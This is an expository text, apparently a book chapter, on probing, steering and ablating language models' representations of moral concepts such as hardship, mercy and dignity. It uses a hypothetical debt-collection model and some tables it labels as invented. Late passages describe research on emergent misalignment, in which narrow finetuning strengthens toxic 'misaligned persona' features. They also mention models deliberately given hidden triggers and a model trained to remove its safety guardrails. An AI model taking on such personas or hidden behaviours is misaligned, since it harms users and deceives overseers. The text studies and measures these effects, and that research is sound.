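If every moral probe detected general goodness or badness, their directions would be nearly the same. Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for six moral foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study reused the 240 single-word pairs on which, as Reblitz-Richardson had found earlier, a bag-of-words classifier already scored 0.86. High accuracy was therefore no surprise, and the comparison concentrated on the angles between directions. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

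cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Random directions in 2,048 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. The cosine between moral directions averaged 0.26 in a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, so they had something in common but were far from identical. To test whether any six probes would have as much in common, Reblitz-Richardson built six more in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

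| Six directions | Compared with | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts | A matched neutral sentence for each example | 0.013 |
| Moral foundations | A matched neutral sentence for each example | 0.26 |
| Non-moral concepts | One set of neutral sentences shared by all six | 0.53 |

The last row shows how easily a tester could create a shared component by accident. Suppose the average activations for the six concepts, c₁ to c₆, and the average for the neutral sentences, n, are all orthogonal and have length 1. Subtracting n from each concept's average gives directions such as c₁ − n and c₂ − n. Their dot product is n · n = 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2, even though the concepts have nothing in common. Giving each example its own neutral twin avoids this.

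The twins rule out one explanation for the 0.26, but they don't rule out emotional charge. Betrayal, cruelty and degradation are upsetting as well as immoral, so the six moral directions may share a response to upsetting text. The non-moral set included sentiment, but only as one concept of six, and there was no reason to expect it to resemble tense or number. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral twins, but did not run it. A fair version would need several related concepts, such as fear of storms, grief after an illness and delight at good weather, because the moral foundations are also related to each other. Until someone runs it, the result supports a component shared by these six moral concepts and absent from six unrelated ones. It would be premature to call that component moral, given how readily Cho and colleagues'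 models mixed different kinds of goodness.

The directions also depended heavily on the examples. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated them in the larger OLMo-2 7B from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested separately. For the same foundation, the old and new directions had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. This is above chance, but two "care" directions from different datasets were less alike than the directions for different foundations within one dataset. A tester's "mercy" direction may likewise depend heavily on the sentences used to build it. The tester can check how much by building a second direction from independently written pairs and comparing the two.

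According to moral foundations theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. If a model followed this scheme, directions for foundations of the same kind would be more alike than directions for foundations of different kinds. Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted grouping with every other way to divide the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only 10 such divisions in total, so even if the predicted grouping had fitted best, the p-value would have been 1/10, and the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

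The p-values in the 1B model ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth. Care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups, clustered together in 10 of the 16 layers. These results don't support the theory's grouping, but they are only weak evidence against it. One more concept would have made significance possible, because seven concepts can be divided into groups of three and four in 35 ways, which gives a minimum p-value of 1/35, or about 0.03.

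### From abstract words to concrete events

A probe for mercy should also work on text unlike its training sentences. The BACH-V probes, for example, were trained on abstract explanations and also worked on stories. To check that each probe was specific to its value, Zhang and colleagues ran all ten on texts about every value. In all six models, the probes generally responded more strongly to texts about their own value than to texts about the others. A probe that detected only general goodness would respond to courage and equality alike, so general goodness is an unlikely explanation for these results.

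The vocabulary explanation is harder to exclude. The prompt for the relevant training sentences required each one to contain the value's name, and some test stories contain it too. One describes a scientist whose persistence was driven by her ego, "not by courage", and another describes a power grid that is not "at rest". A probe that responded to the words "courage" and "rest" would score these stories highly, although the first denies that courage was involved and the second isn't about human rest. The researchers also tested the probes on the models' reasoning about stories, but their prompt asked the models to analyse the story only in terms of human values. The replies probably named the values often, which makes that test easier to pass.

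The researchers chose each probe's layer using the same abstract passages they later used for the abstract test, so those scores may be slightly too high. The story results, which matter most here, don't have this problem. To strengthen them, a tester could remove every story that contains the value's name or a closely related word and recalculate the scores.

The ten values are also easy to tell apart. Patriotism and satiety rarely appear in the same story, whereas mercy overlaps with kindness, forgiveness and generosity. For the debt collector, the tester could train a probe on essays about mercy and then apply it to the sentence in which the landlord pays for the window his tenant broke. The probe should score that sentence higher than the one in which he sends the tenant the bill, and higher than one in which he pays for a window that a storm broke. Paying for storm damage may be generous,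 but there is no one to be merciful to.

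## Comparing stages of training to find where the concept came from

Even if a hardship probe passes every check on the finished debt-collection model, the tester does not know when the model began to encode hardship. It could have begun in pre-training, in the training that turned the model into an assistant, or in the training that rewarded it only for recovering money. To find out, the tester runs the same test on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

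### Reusing a probe and refitting it

The texts, the token position and the scoring should stay the same at every checkpoint, but it is less obvious what to do with the probe. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that GRPO, the reward-training algorithm described earlier, updates all of a model's parameters and gives no guarantee that a direction found before training stays fixed. Suppose the average gap between hardship texts and other texts has length D, and training rotates it by an angle θ. The old direction then measures a gap of only

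D cos θ.

If the concept's direction rotated by 60° between checkpoints, the old probe would measure half the gap between the texts, even if the new checkpoint separated them as well as the old one does. The tester therefore applies the old probe to the new checkpoint and also fits a new probe there.

| Old probe on the new checkpoint | New probe on the new checkpoint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
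| Works | Works | The encoding survived in much the same form |
| Fails | Works | The encoding survived, but its direction or scale changed |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |
| Works | Fails | The new probe had too few texts or a bad fit |

A reward-silent training run also needs a control run. The tester trains one copy of the collector on real payments and another for the same number of steps with the payments shuffled among the letters. Suppose the hardship probe's AUROC is 0.88 before training, 0.93 after training on real payments and 0.92 after training on shuffled ones. Only 0.01 of the 0.05 rise comes from the link between letters and payments. The other 0.04 could come from anything the two runs share, such as exposure to thousands of debt files.

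Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that researchers can identify the subject from the bias. A collector's activations may carry a similar trace of debt collection, and a hardship probe could respond to that trace.

### Moral words first, moral context later

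OLMo-2 1B has public checkpoints from early in pre-training, so researchers can see when moral information appears. Reblitz-Richardson tested 37 checkpoints, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, by which point the model had processed about 76 billion tokens. Onset here means the first checkpoint at which a probe's accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70.

| What the sentence pairs contrast | Bag-of-words accuracy | Onset (step) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
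|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment ("excellent" or "terrible" food) | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context (lying to protect or to humiliate a brother) | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The probe succeeded first on moral words, then on feelings, then on moral context and then on grammar. This order exactly matches the bag-of-words column, with the probe succeeding earlier where the answer is easier to predict from vocabulary alone. The timing may therefore reflect the test sentences more than the order in which the model learned things. The onset for moral context is also uncertain, since it came at step 4,000 in two splits of the data and at step 7,000 in two others.

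The test on a construction left out of training is better evidence, because vocabulary hardly helps there. Accuracy was 0.55 before the model was trained, close to guessing. It rose to 0.67 by step 2,000 and 0.78 by step 5,000, then levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000, well above the 0.60 that a bag-of-words classifier scored. By step 5,000 the model had been trained on roughly 10 billion tokens, or half a percent of the 2.2 trillion used for the finished model. At least in this small model, context-dependent moral information was readable long before anyone could have trained the model on preferences or rewards.

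### How much noise the encoding can take

By step 4,000 the probe for morally loaded words was right about 95% of the time, and its accuracy barely moved afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise the probe could tolerate. The critical noise of a layer is

σ* = min{σ : accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6}, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

An encoding with a low σ* is fragile. A high σ* can mean that the two kinds of sentence lie far apart, or that many directions encode the same distinction, so noise in one of them has little effect.

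A high σ* can also mean that the activations are large. In the raw results, late layers tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times the size. Multiplying a layer's activations by eight would make its σ* eight times higher without encoding anything extra. Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by rescaling each layer's activations to the same typical size. The ratio between late and early layers then stayed near 2. The correction also removed an apparent decline in robustness. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the raw average fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while the rescaled average rose from 13.8 to 15.0.

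The correction also shrank the measured effect of how morality is taught. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on tales by Aesop, Grimm and Andersen, one on template-generated declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin as a control. Probes on the three copies were almost equally accurate (0.74, 0.75 and 0.75), but the copy trained on declarations was more fragile. Its activations were also about 10% smaller, which alone would make it look more fragile. With scale corrected, its critical noise was 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two copies trained on natural prose. The estimated difference between tales and declarations was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

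That interval barely excludes zero, and it doesn't show how much the result would vary across repeated training runs. The copy trained on Darwin also did about as well as the one trained on fairy tales, so moral content probably didn't make the difference. The copy trained on declarations had largely memorised its templates, and a more natural reading is that varied prose leaves a more robust encoding than repeated slogans.

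### Base models and their post-trained versions

Most developers don't release early checkpoints, but many release a base model and its post-trained version. Yu and colleagues compared seven such pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built a direction for each of five moral foundations from about 200 one-sentence scenarios. Then they scored Reddit posts along each direction and measured how well the scores separated posts that people had labelled with that foundation from comparison posts:

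W̃₁ = W₁(A, B) / σ_pooled.

W₁ is the average distance the scores in group A would have to move to match those in group B, and σ_pooled is the standard deviation within the groups. The result is on roughly the same scale as Cohen's d.

All 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation showed significant separation, so a model doesn't need post-training to encode these foundations. The effects ranged from weak to moderate, with W̃₁ between 0.16 and 0.71. If the scores were normally distributed, a post with the foundation would outscore a comparison post about 55% of the time at the low end and 69% at the high end. A lender couldn't use such a score to judge individual letters. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest, and the ranking stayed the same when Yu and colleagues switched to Cohen's d or AUROC.

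The effect of post-training varied across models. It raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the separation for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34, and in Llama-3.1-70B it changed the separation for each foundation by at most 0.14. The Llama models also became more consistent across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, posts with a foundation scored lower than comparison posts, the reverse of what they should do, in 33% of layers before post-training and 4% after.

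The gains are more convincing than the losses because the method favoured the base model. Yu and colleagues measured the change at the layer where the base model had done best. Any foundation that moved to another layer during post-training would therefore look weaker, and part of the base model's lead at its best layer was probably luck that a second measurement wouldn't repeat. Llama and Mistral improved despite both effects, while some of Qwen's decline could be an artefact. Some of the decline is probably real, though, because steering also had less effect on the Qwen models after post-training.

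### An experiment that found little in base models

An experiment with legal principles seems to contradict these results. Claude Opus 4.5 read 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases and rated how strongly each of five principles (free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism and privacy) had driven the court's opinion. Several open models were then asked to rule on each case, given its facts, the legal question and the names of the principles. A linear regression was used to predict the ratings from the models' activations at the last token of the prompt. With most post-trained models, it did better than regressions on shuffled ratings more than 99% of the time, but with base models it didn't do so consistently.

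The two results are compatible. For one thing, 49 cases are very few. Even for a score fixed in advance, the smallest correlation that 49 cases have an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.39. In groups of equal size, an effect of size d corresponds to a correlation of

r = d / √(d² + 4),

so the strongest effect in Yu and colleagues' base models, 0.71, amounts to a correlation of 0.33. An experiment with 49 cases would probably have missed it. A regression can combine many directions and so find stronger correlations than a single fixed score, but it also has thousands of weights to fit from those few cases.

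The choice of token probably explains why post-trained models passed and base models didn't. The small sample can't explain it, because both were tested on the same cases. At the end of the prompt, a post-trained model is about to write a ruling, and the principles it will cite have to affect the activation there. A base model is about to continue a document that could take many directions. Most of the base models in this experiment produced incoherent replies, including web spam. Such a model could encode due process while processing the facts of the case but carry none of it to the last token.

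Consistent with this explanation, copying activations from post-trained Gemma 2 27B into its base version made the base version cite the relevant principles. This suggests that the base version's remaining layers could already use the information once they received it. However, the same procedure mostly failed in the other models, and steering was erratic. Steering Gemma away from a principle removed it from the ruling in five cases but made it more prominent in seven.

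Qwen departed from the general pattern in both experiments. The legal principles were less readable in the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 32B than in the base version, and Yu and colleagues measured mostly small declines in the larger Qwen2.5 models.

To test the explanation directly, someone could read the base models' activations at the end of the case facts, or rewrite the prompt as the opening of a published opinion, which a base model would naturally continue. The debt collector example needs the same precaution. If the tester reads activations at the last token before the reply, a base model may appear to lack a concept of hardship only because it isn't about to write a letter.

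### Getting moral judgments out of base models without labels

Base models also answer moral questions badly when someone simply asks them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested whether the knowledge was missing or only hard to get out. They used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which gives the model no correct answers. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels y₁, …, yₙ for the claims x₁, …, xₙ that makes

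Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

as large as possible, with a penalty for contradictions. The probabilities come from the base model itself. The search starts with a few random labels and keeps proposing changes, mostly accepting those that raise the score. In effect, it looks for the labelling in which each answer is easiest to predict from the others.

On a sample from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored barely above chance when prompted directly. With the coherent labels, all four models in the study reached at least 81% and beat chatbots that received many worked examples. Results on the ETHICS benchmark varied by question type. Mistral-7B rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

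The method also reduced bias in statements about who has which human rights. The error rate was 12% for base models, about 10% for chatbots and 4% for the coherent labels. Socioeconomic status was among the categories that improved most, which matters for a model that will deal with people in debt.

This is behavioural evidence, but the answers come from the model's own predictions, so the information must have been in its activations. A tester who had only questioned the base model would have missed it. However, both benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen some of the questions and answers during pre-training. The search also favours whichever concept ties the examples together most strongly. It works for right and wrong because that distinction is prominent in human writing. Given examples of polite humiliation, it might find politeness instead of the subtler concept of dignity,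 and that failure would be weak evidence that the model doesn't encode dignity.

### How lightly reward training touches the model

If moral information is mostly there before post-training, the next question is how much rewarding the collector for payments would disturb that information. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven algorithms and found that reinforcement learning had changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters. The changes were spread over nearly all of the weight matrices.

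Rounding explains part of this. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps few significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that an update smaller than about |w|/256 leaves the stored value of a weight w unchanged. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, and reward training usually takes smaller steps. Small updates can still accumulate outside the stored value and eventually change it. Consistent with this, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of changed weights grows as training goes on. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reward training tends to avoid the weights that matter most to each layer's main directions, and that rounding only makes this tendency more visible.

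Similarity between activations looks even more reassuring. *PRISM* (2026) compared models before and after reward training using centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. For centred activations X and Y from the same texts,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The values stayed above 0.998 in three models. An earlier stage of training on selected text had changed the geometry much more.

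A high CKA score does not show that dignity survived. If the activations vary equally along 1,000 independent directions and training replaces one of them with unrelated noise, CKA is still 999/1,000 = 0.999. The model could therefore lose a concept completely and still score above 0.998. Only a probe for that concept can show whether it is still there.

Other work compares reward training with supervised fine-tuning on examples. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that fine-tuning created many new internal features and erased others, while reward training mostly kept the original ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a similar contrast in abilities. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with a reward that recorded only success or failure. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while models that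 learned the same tasks from examples lost much more of their earlier ability.

Their explanation is that reward training samples answers from the model itself and reweights them, so among the many ways to solve a task it tends to find one close to what the model already did. They measured closeness by

E_x[KL(π₀ ‖ π)],

the average divergence between the answer probabilities before training, π₀, and after it, π, on prompts x from the new task. This number predicted forgetting well in a small test network (R² = 0.96) and moderately well in language models (R² = 0.71). The algorithm itself was not decisive. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on examples written by a reward-trained model, it forgot no more than the reward-trained one.

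For a value that doesn't affect the reward, this predicts that the collector will stay near its starting point. If courteous and degrading letters receive the same reward, nothing pushes the model away from its original level of courtesy. The prediction doesn't cover the case in which degrading letters receive more reward, because the high-reward solutions are then further from the starting point.

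### A reward with no moral content

A reward can also engage representations that seem unrelated to it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to move through a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. In one version, the model was rewarded for reaching a ruler and penalized for reaching a card index, while receipts were neutral. The researchers then extracted one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished moves, and tested both on tasks outside the maze.

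The punishment direction made words for failure and impossibility more probable and resembled the model's directions for negative emotions. Steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express more uncertainty. The reward direction did the reverse. The two directions were nearly opposite, and they remained opposed when Han and colleagues compared each group of moves only with moves that ended on a neutral square. They needed this comparison because the subtraction alone could have produced the opposition, since a − b and b − a are always exact opposites.

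The effects persisted when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, so they did not depend on the symbols. They also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reward training with training on examples, so they are not specific to reward. The maze training did not create them either, because adding the direction changed behaviour in the same ways in a model that had not been trained on the maze, and even in one with no post-training. Han and colleagues conclude that training used an axis that already existed. They call it functional welfare, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

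It is less clear that "welfare" is the right name. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) notes that the axis has a cosine of only 0.12 with a direction for positive and negative emotion from other research. That is more than chance, but the two are almost perpendicular. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that steering along the axis changes a model's confidence, backtracking and refusals of harmless requests together. A concept as broad as "this is going well" or "this is going badly" would fit all these results.

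This axis complicates the comparison of stages. Rewarding the collector for payments could make its activations shift along the axis in response to successful letters. If a dignity direction overlaps with the axis, the dignity probe's scores will then shift too, even though the model has learned nothing about dignity. To check for this, the tester can build a direction from letters that brought in money and equally courteous letters that didn't, remove that direction from the activations, and run the dignity probe again.

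### Old parts in new behaviour

The maze experiment traced one direction back to the base model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the same kind of reuse among individual neurons. A neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, so researchers can compare its vector and the passages that make it fire before and after training. Shone and Dunlap did this for models that researchers had deliberately given hidden triggers, broadly harmful behaviour or traits absorbed from another model's outputs. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training.

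For the collector, the tester could find the neurons whose vectors lie closest to the hardship direction and check whether the same passages activate them in the base model. If they do, the reward-trained model is probably using a distinction the base model already had. If a neuron that fired on gardening articles in the base model now fires on job losses, that would be evidence of a new distinction. Shone and Dunlap's models came from finetuning for particular behaviours, not from reward-silent training, so the tester should run this check instead of assuming the answer.

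Harmful reuse is the best-documented kind. Finetuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this to features for "misaligned personas", especially one for a toxic persona. Strengthening these features made models more misaligned, and suppressing them reduced the misalignment. The same thing happened when models learned the bad behaviour from rewards instead of examples. Training on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the effect, even if the data had nothing to do with alignment.

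In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Harmful finetuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models back to near their normal rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text connected to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

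So a narrow lesson can strengthen a broad tendency that a model picked up earlier from fiction in its training data. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) observes that a leading version of the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether the persona explains everything the model does. But the account still gives the tester reason to worry that if a collector's humiliating letters recover more money, training might strengthen a general feature for cruelty, even though the reward never mentions it.

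A dignity test that uses only debt letters would detect this poorly, because the model may have learned only a new style for debt letters. The tester should also run the pairs about the food parcel, the guard and the old man's soup before and after reward training, and have the model write replies in those settings. If a cruelty feature becomes more active there and the replies turn contemptuous, while the copy trained on shuffled payments shows neither change, then training on the payments has changed more than how the model collects debts.

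## Intervening to see whether the concept affects decisions

Even if a hardship probe works at every checkpoint, the collector may encode hardship without using it in its decisions. To find out, the tester has to change the activations while the model runs and keep the case file the same.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. Steering replaces h with

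h + αv,

where α sets the size and sign of the push. Ablation replaces h with

h − v(v · h).

The number v · h is the component of h along v, and ablation sets it to zero. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4).

Zero isn't always a neutral value. Suppose the component along the hardship direction averages 12 for files with a job loss and 8 for other files. Ablation removes the difference between them, but it also pushes every file far outside its usual range. It is safer to set the component to its overall average, which is 10 if the two kinds of file are equally common:

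h − v(v · h) + v(v · h̄).

We can use the same numbers to choose a realistic steering strength, α. A job loss moves the component by 4, so α = 4 imitates a job loss, while α = 40 creates a state that no case file would produce.

The tester also has to choose where to intervene. If the tester ablates a direction at only one layer, later layers may be able to recover information about the job loss from other tokens in the file, so Jisun removed the empathy directions at every layer and every token.

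The best direction for a probe may be a poor one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three models:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹m.

Here m is the difference of means, Σ measures how widely texts of the same kind spread, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives less weight to noisy differences, and a large λ brings w close to m. Probes worked best with a fairly small λ, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for m. To compare steering fairly, they set the strength of each direction so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Steering worked best with directions closer to m. The best probe direction shifted the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as m did, but it steered sentiment about as well as m.

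The choice of direction also matters for ablation. If v has a cosine of c with m, ablating v leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the gap between the two averages. Reblitz-Richardson's logistic and difference-of-means directions had a cosine of about 0.7, so ablating a logistic direction with that cosine would leave about 71% of the gap, while ablating m would leave none. In either case, the tester should train a new probe on the ablated activations to see how much information about hardship remains.

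### How much of the hardship effect disappears

The tester takes 400 pairs of case files that differ only in whether the debtor lost a job, and records which letters offer instalments. The results in this table are invented.

| Direction ablated | Offers after a job loss | Offers without a job loss | Effect of the job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Hardship | 45% | 39% | 6 points |
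| Random | 61% | 38% | 23 points |
| Sad text | 58% | 38% | 20 points |
| Politeness | 40% | 16% | 24 points |

Without any intervention, a job loss raises the share of offers by 24 points. Ablating the hardship direction leaves 6 of them, so the share of the effect that disappears is

1 − 6/24 = 75%.

The politeness row shows why the tester needs both kinds of file. Ablating politeness reduces offers to people who lost their jobs from 62% to 40%, a bigger drop than ablating hardship causes. But offers to everyone else fall just as much, so the collector has become less lenient in general and still responds to job losses as before.

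The 75% estimate is imprecise. For each pair, the tester calculates how much the ablation reduced the effect of the job loss. The average reduction is 0.18. If the reductions have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.6/√400 = 0.03 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.24. Dividing by the original effect of 0.24 gives a range from about 50% to 100%, without allowing for uncertainty in the original effect.

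Several controls make the result easier to trust:

- **Random directions of equal size.** A random direction in thousands of dimensions usually has only a small component in any activation, so ablating it hardly changes anything. For a fair comparison, the random change has to be as long as the vector that the hardship ablation removed. The tester should try at least 20 random directions, for the same reason as with randomised copies of a network.
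- **A competing direction.** Hardship files are sadder than other files, so the tester also ablates a direction for sad text. In the table, this removes only 4 of the 24 points.
- **Coherence.** A model that writes nonsense also stops offering instalments. The tester should read a sample of the letters and check how well the altered model predicts ordinary text.
- **Off-target effects.** The letters should still state the right name, debt and deadline.
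- **A sensitive outcome.** Telling the collector to offer instalments to anyone who lost a job should raise the measured rate. If it doesn't, the measure can't detect an effect of ablation either.

The tester can also run the test in reverse by adding the natural gap of 4 to files without a job loss. If offers rise from 38% to 52%, the direction reproduces 14 of the 24 points. Together, the two results would be good evidence that the collector uses the information, but they wouldn't show that it holds leniency as a value.

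No study covered here has run this complete test on hardship, mercy or dignity. The published experiments mostly use steering, and the outcomes they measure range from questionnaire answers to choices that require the model to give something up.

### Questionnaires

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 of their models along directions for five moral foundations while the models filled in a questionnaire about those foundations. They scored each answer by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with steering strength and fell when they reversed the direction. For four of the models, they also steered with the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction, which had a stronger effect than the original direction in 17 of 20 combinations.

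The result is consistent across models, but questionnaire answers are weak evidence that the concept affects decisions. Answering a questionnaire involves no trade-off, and a direction built from scenarios about care could raise the ratings just by making the model more likely to agree with statements about care. Yu and colleagues also selected the layer for each model by how well its answers responded to steering, which makes a regular response more likely. The same steering shifted answers about political ideology and Schwartz's values. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared structure, since the shifts matched known links between moral and political views. It also means that steering towards one foundation affects more than that foundation.

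### The wording of replies

Free text is a more natural outcome, but it is harder to score. Jisun's partial gains in warmth, about 26% of the natural gap in Qwen and 4% in Gemma, required pushes of eight standard deviations along the resonance direction. The texts used to build the six directions differed by only 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations, so a push several times the natural difference produced only part of the natural change. In Qwen, the gain was 0.29, much larger than for any of 12 random directions of the same length, which averaged 0.016. Adding the recognition direction didn't raise the warmth score, so not every empathy direction raises warmth.

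The scoring methods limit what these results can show. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but showed different amounts of understanding, and the recognition classifier couldn't reliably distinguish them. Six human raters did little better than chance on pairs designed to differ in warmth (23 of 42 correct), so it's unclear whether readers would notice the gain in Qwen.

Adding the recognition direction had no measurable effect in Gemma, but ablating it lowered the classifier's recognition score from 0.31 to 0.11. It also shortened the replies from about 100 words to 66. After Jisun adjusted for length, the drop in a language model's ratings was no longer significant, but the classifier's score still fell by 0.19. Something in that direction may therefore be necessary for recognition, even though adding more of it doesn't help. The ablation tests in Llama and Qwen used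 only 15 prompts and could have missed a drop smaller than about one point on a seven-point scale.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, split supportive replies into three parts: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions to explore it. They built a direction for each part in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Steering along each direction at a middle layer raised the score for its part in all three models, but often changed the other scores too. In Llama, the direction for asking questions raised the question score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.225. The directions for asking questions and interpreting were partly opposed, with cosines from −0.45 to −0.53.

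Ha and colleagues scored the same replies with a second judge, a language model given the original rating instructions. It mostly agreed with the classifier about feelings and questions, but not always about interpretation. When they doubled the push towards interpretation in Qwen, the classifier's score rose by 0.47 while the second judge's stayed the same. The steering may have produced text that the classifier scores highly without adding any interpretation. They also checked fluency in Llama by measuring how well the steered model predicted ordinary text. Its predictions were slightly worse at normal steering strength and worse still at double strength.

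### Choices with something at stake

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a small Qwen model while it played games from experimental economics. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with an altruism vector. The money wasn't real, but the model had to choose between giving it away and keeping it, so the amount it gave is a better measure of its decisions than agreement with a statement. Steering away from altruism didn't reliably make the model selfish, and strong steering in that direction even increased some offers.

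Sun and Zhang built the forgiveness vector from responses that favoured second chances and responses that favoured caution after a betrayal. Adding it made the model sound more forgiving in every game, according to another language model, but made its choices less forgiving in several. In one of these, a trust game, the other player had previously kept everything. With strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and consider what it could gain by investing.

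A collector could fail in the same way by writing warmly about fresh starts while demanding full payment by Friday. A judge that rates only tone would count this letter as successful steering towards mercy. The tester should record the terms separately from the tone, such as the amount demanded, the deadline and whether the letter waives the fee.

### A need that the task leaves out

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) is the closest published test to the collector's situation. Cadile defines empathy in action as willingness to turn away from a requested goal to help someone in need, even when this hurts progress toward the goal. The study uses five game scenarios in which helping conflicts with the goal. In one, the objective is to collect coins, and the player sees someone being harassed but earns no coins for helping them.

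Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of responses to these scenarios, with one empathic response and one task-focused response in each pair. For each of three smaller models, Cadile built a difference-of-means direction from 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15. One of these models, Dolphin, is a version of Llama trained to remove its safety guardrails.

| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Steering success | Coherent output |
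|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 1.000 | 61.7% | 90% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 65.3% | 100% |
| Dolphin | 0.996 | 94.4%, towards empathy only | 30% to 50% |

Detection was nearly perfect, including in Dolphin, the uncensored model. With 15 pairs, there are 225 comparisons between an empathic and a task-focused text, and an AUROC of 0.996 means Dolphin's direction got one of them wrong. Cadile concludes that the encoding doesn't depend on safety training. This is plausible and fits the evidence that base models already encode moral foundations. But Dolphin is only one model, and it was tested on text by other models that were trained to be considerate. Its high score shows that it can distinguish their empathic writing from their task-focused writing, not that it is inclined to help.

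The test set is also small. Even if all 15 pairs are classified correctly, the true accuracy could be as low as 80%, and Cadile picked the best layer using the same pairs. The bigger problem is how the two writers produced the texts. One system prompt asked for a response that puts compassion ahead of efficiency, and the other asked for one that treats everything in the scenario as a variable to optimise. The resulting texts differ in tone, vocabulary and purpose. Removing 41 words such as "compassion" left Phi-3's score at 1.000, so those words alone don't explain it, but the other differences in style remained.

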